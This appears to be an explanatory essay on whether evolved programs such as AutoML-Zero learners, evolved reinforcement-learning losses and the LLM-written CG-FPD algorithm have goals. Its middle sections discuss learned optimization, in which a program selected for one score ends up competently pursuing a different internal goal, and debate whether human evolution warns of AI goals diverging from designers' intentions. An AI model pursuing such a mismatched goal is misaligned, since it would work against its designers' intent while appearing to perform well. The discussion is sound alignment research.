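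Integrated information theory is better known as a theory of consciousness, and critics have mostly attacked it as one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large, regular network of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues objected that any network with feedback has a feedforward equivalent with the same behavior, so no behavioral experiment could show that the difference matters. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network could in principle solve any task, but replies that networks with feedback need fewer elements and that animats evolved higher Φ in a harder block-catching task.

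Both objections also count against Φ as a guide to goals. Two switches that copy each other have a positive Φ and no goal. Engineers could in principle build a feedforward circuit that plays chess by looking three moves ahead. It would compare positions by how good they were for its side, but by Albantakis's condition it couldn't have a goal. Her broader point, which doesn't depend on Φ, is that if having a goal requires a particular internal structure, we can't tell from equal scores which animats have one.

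### A search that produced a learner

The chess program searches because people wrote it that way. In AutoML-Zero, evolution had to produce the procedure itself. Each candidate has three parts:

1. Setup prepares the memory.
2. Predict receives an example, such as a small picture, and outputs an answer.
3. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory.

The computer runs Predict and Learn in turn on the training examples. It then runs Predict alone on new examples to get the score. Mutation inserts, removes or changes instructions at random. The instructions are basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix.

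In the main experiment, Real and colleagues started with empty programs and evolved them on tasks of telling two kinds of picture apart. The best evolved program was right 84.06% of the time on the final test, compared with 82.22% for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.65% for a linear method. Evolution found several techniques that researchers already used, such as adding up the network's settings during training.

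An earlier experiment gave the programs only the operations that a known solution needed. A neural network with random weights (numerical settings) generated the correct answers, and the programs had to reproduce them. When there was only one such network, the evolved program contained its weights as fixed numbers. When there were many tasks, for example 100, each needing different weights, the evolved program learned the weights from examples using backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

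The learner has an instruction that subtracts its prediction from the correct answer, and it uses this error to adjust its weights. Suppose a learner has a single weight w, predicts w·x, and adds 0.1 × error × x to w after each example. If w is 1, x is 2 and the correct answer is 6, it predicts 2, so the error is 4. It raises w to 1.8, and its next prediction is 3.6. If someone changes the correct answer to −6, the same code lowers w from 1 to −0.6, and the next prediction is −1.2.

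While the program is learning, it therefore adjusts when the target changes, because the correct answer it receives represents the outcome sought and affects what it does. But it can't switch to another way of reaching the target. Suppose a fault reverses the sign of every prediction before the program computes the error. With w at 1 and a correct answer of 6, the output is −2 and the error is 8. The program raises w to 2.6, and the output becomes −5.2, which is further from 6. When learning stops, only Predict runs, and the program no longer receives a correct answer or computes an error.

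The learner also optimizes something slightly different from what the search scored. It reduces its error on the training examples, but the search scored it on new ones. A learner that memorizes the training examples can therefore have low error on them and still score badly. When Real and colleagues provided only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a step that added random noise inside the network, which makes memorizing harder. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did so.

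### Learners that evolve their own objectives

Later searches evolved the objective itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to earn more. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) evolved the loss, a formula the agent tries to minimize. They scored each formula by the reward that agents collected while training with it. Mutations were made without regard to whether they would help, and some runs started from random formulas. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which moves an estimate of future reward closer to the next reward plus the next estimate.

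An agent can learn faster if its reward differs from the score it is judged by. Suppose a simulated animal scores a point whenever it eats, but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. If only eating earns a reward, the animal has to drink and then eat by chance before it learns anything. A reward for drinking helps it learn the first step. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* reports that evolved rewards of this general kind beat the obvious reward for the task in a small world with food and water.

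Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had language models write whole learning algorithms. Their prompt described the task and ruled out most standard methods. One of the two best algorithms, CG-FPD, trains an agent like this:

1. Learn a model that predicts the effects of actions.
2. Generate many short sequences of actions and use the model to predict where each would lead.
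3. Score each sequence. Predicted reward raises the score, as does every step on which the episode is predicted to continue.
4. Generate more sequences like the best ones.
5. Train the agent to take the first actions of the high-scoring sequences.

This is an explicit search for actions that score well on a stored objective, which differs from the one the researchers scored. In one of their training tasks, a car has to drive out of a valley, and the episode ends when it succeeds, so the bonus for continuing favors failure. The other rewards evidently outweighed the bonus, because CG-FPD did better on this task than the three standard methods tested. In the other training task that ends with success, CG-FPD did worse than two of the three, though the bonus may not be the reason.

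The second algorithm also penalizes ending the episode and adds a bonus when the agent's actions greatly change the predicted outcome. Sygkounas and colleagues did not include the penalty or the bonus in the fitness function.

In a search from October 2026, a language model edited algorithms that already worked. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports better average results on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The evolved versions usually changed the loss for estimating future reward so that extreme errors counted for less. The gains depend heavily on the starting point. With stronger versions of one algorithm, the median gain fell from 39.8% to 2.6%, though over fewer tasks. Results can also be erratic; one program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs of the same task.

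### How a program could end up with the wrong goal

These cases support part of a broader argument central to Hubinger and colleagues' paper on learned optimization. Selection acts on what programs do in the situations they meet during the run. If an internal goal leads to the same behavior in those situations as the scored goal, programs with either goal get the same score, and either kind can evolve. When the situation changes, a program with the wrong internal goal may pursue it just as competently as before.

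Suppose the exit of every training maze has a lamp beside it. A program that has memorized a route will hit a wall if someone rearranges the maze. A program that plans a route to the lamp will still reach the lamp in the new maze, even if someone has moved it far from the exit. The second program has a goal, which is to reach the lamp rather than the exit.

Human drives are the usual biological example. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how evolution first built in fixed behaviors, such as growing towards light, and later gave animals drives such as hunger. Evolution supplied the hunger, and a person works out how to satisfy it, for example by opening a fridge and eating a slice of cheese.

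A commenter on *Optimisation* suggests that selection is likely to produce agents that predict and plan when the environment is so complicated and varied that it's easier to leave local decisions to the agents. The imitation experiment in AutoML-Zero fits this, at least for learning. Each network to be imitated had 72 weights. Hard-coding 100 such networks would take 7,200 numbers plus a way to select the right set, whereas the evolved learner has 14 instructions. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* also says that a substitute reward may help when environments vary or change, or when lifetimes are short.

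A mismatch also seems more likely when a program can't observe what the search scores. An animal can taste sugar but can't observe how many descendants it will have. Similarly, the programs in AutoML-Zero never receive the correct answers to the examples used to score them.

The experiments don't establish the whole argument, though. Their designers had already provided a place for an inner objective. Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved only losses, and every AutoML-Zero program has a part that receives correct answers. CG-FPD is the closest to a planner with a mismatched goal, but a language model wrote it, so it isn't evidence of what blind variation can do.

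### Is human evolution a guide to trained AI?

Some people who worry about AI cite human evolution as a warning that a trained system may become much more capable while its goals diverge from its designers'. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution and AI training are too different for this comparison. Evolution changes the genes slightly in each generation, while each brain learns from scratch. At two adjustments a second, a brain makes over a billion in 20 years, and most of what it has learned is lost at death. Human abilities grew suddenly once culture preserved some of that learning. AI developers put most of their computing into training one large model, so Pope sees no comparable loss of learning for a model to overcome.

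He also rejects the comparison between the change in human behavior since ancestral times and a trained system that fails in new conditions. He describes ancient and modern humans as two different training runs because, he argues, the brains of people today learned in the modern environment, from rewards such as the taste of ice cream, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern one.

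This is a good reason not to predict the behavior of trained models from human history. It doesn't refute the argument about the lamp, which requires only a process that rates behavior and two goals that lead to the same behavior during training. We need experiments on trained systems to learn how often such a process produces the wrong goal, and Pope agrees that these are better evidence than evolution.

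Pope's objection also has less force against evolved learning algorithms, because the search that produces them has the two levels he describes. Sygkounas and colleagues gave every candidate algorithm 25 complete training runs, each starting with an untrained agent, and selected algorithms by the results. Pope knows of such methods but considers them too inefficient to matter much for AI development. The successes so far are on small tasks, so they give little reason to think he is wrong.

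Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a model's error. Commenters on *Optimisation* disagree about whether this counts as selection. One points out that it has no population of competing candidates. Another replies that gradient descent and evolution both take small local steps with little or no foresight. Even if so, that similarity alone doesn't show that they are equally likely to produce a mismatched goal.

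### Which evolved programs have goals?

The table compares several evolved programs on three requirements. The first is part of the test for a goal representation, the second is a version of the causal test of agency, and the third is close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Nobody has run all these tests, so the answers are inferred from how the programs work.

| Evolved program | Follows a changed target? | Adapts if its actions have the opposite effect? | Compares options using a stored objective? |
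|---|---|---|---|
| The formula x·x + (x + 1) | No | No | No |
| Block-catching animats | No | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| AutoML-Zero's backpropagation learner, during learning | Yes | No | No |
| The same program after learning | No | No | No |
| CG-FPD, while training an agent | Yes | Yes, once its model has caught up | Yes |
| The agent after training with CG-FPD | No | No | No |

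The animats still have a goal on the more permissive behavioral accounts of goals, because they catch small blocks from many different starting positions. They also have one on Dennett's view, to the extent that treating them as having a goal is the easiest way to predict their behavior. The backpropagation learner corrects its errors as a thermostat does, and has a goal only in a similarly weak sense.

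CG-FPD meets all three requirements, but only during training. The agent it trains chooses each action without planning, so it may keep behaving as it learned to from the planner even after the reward has changed.
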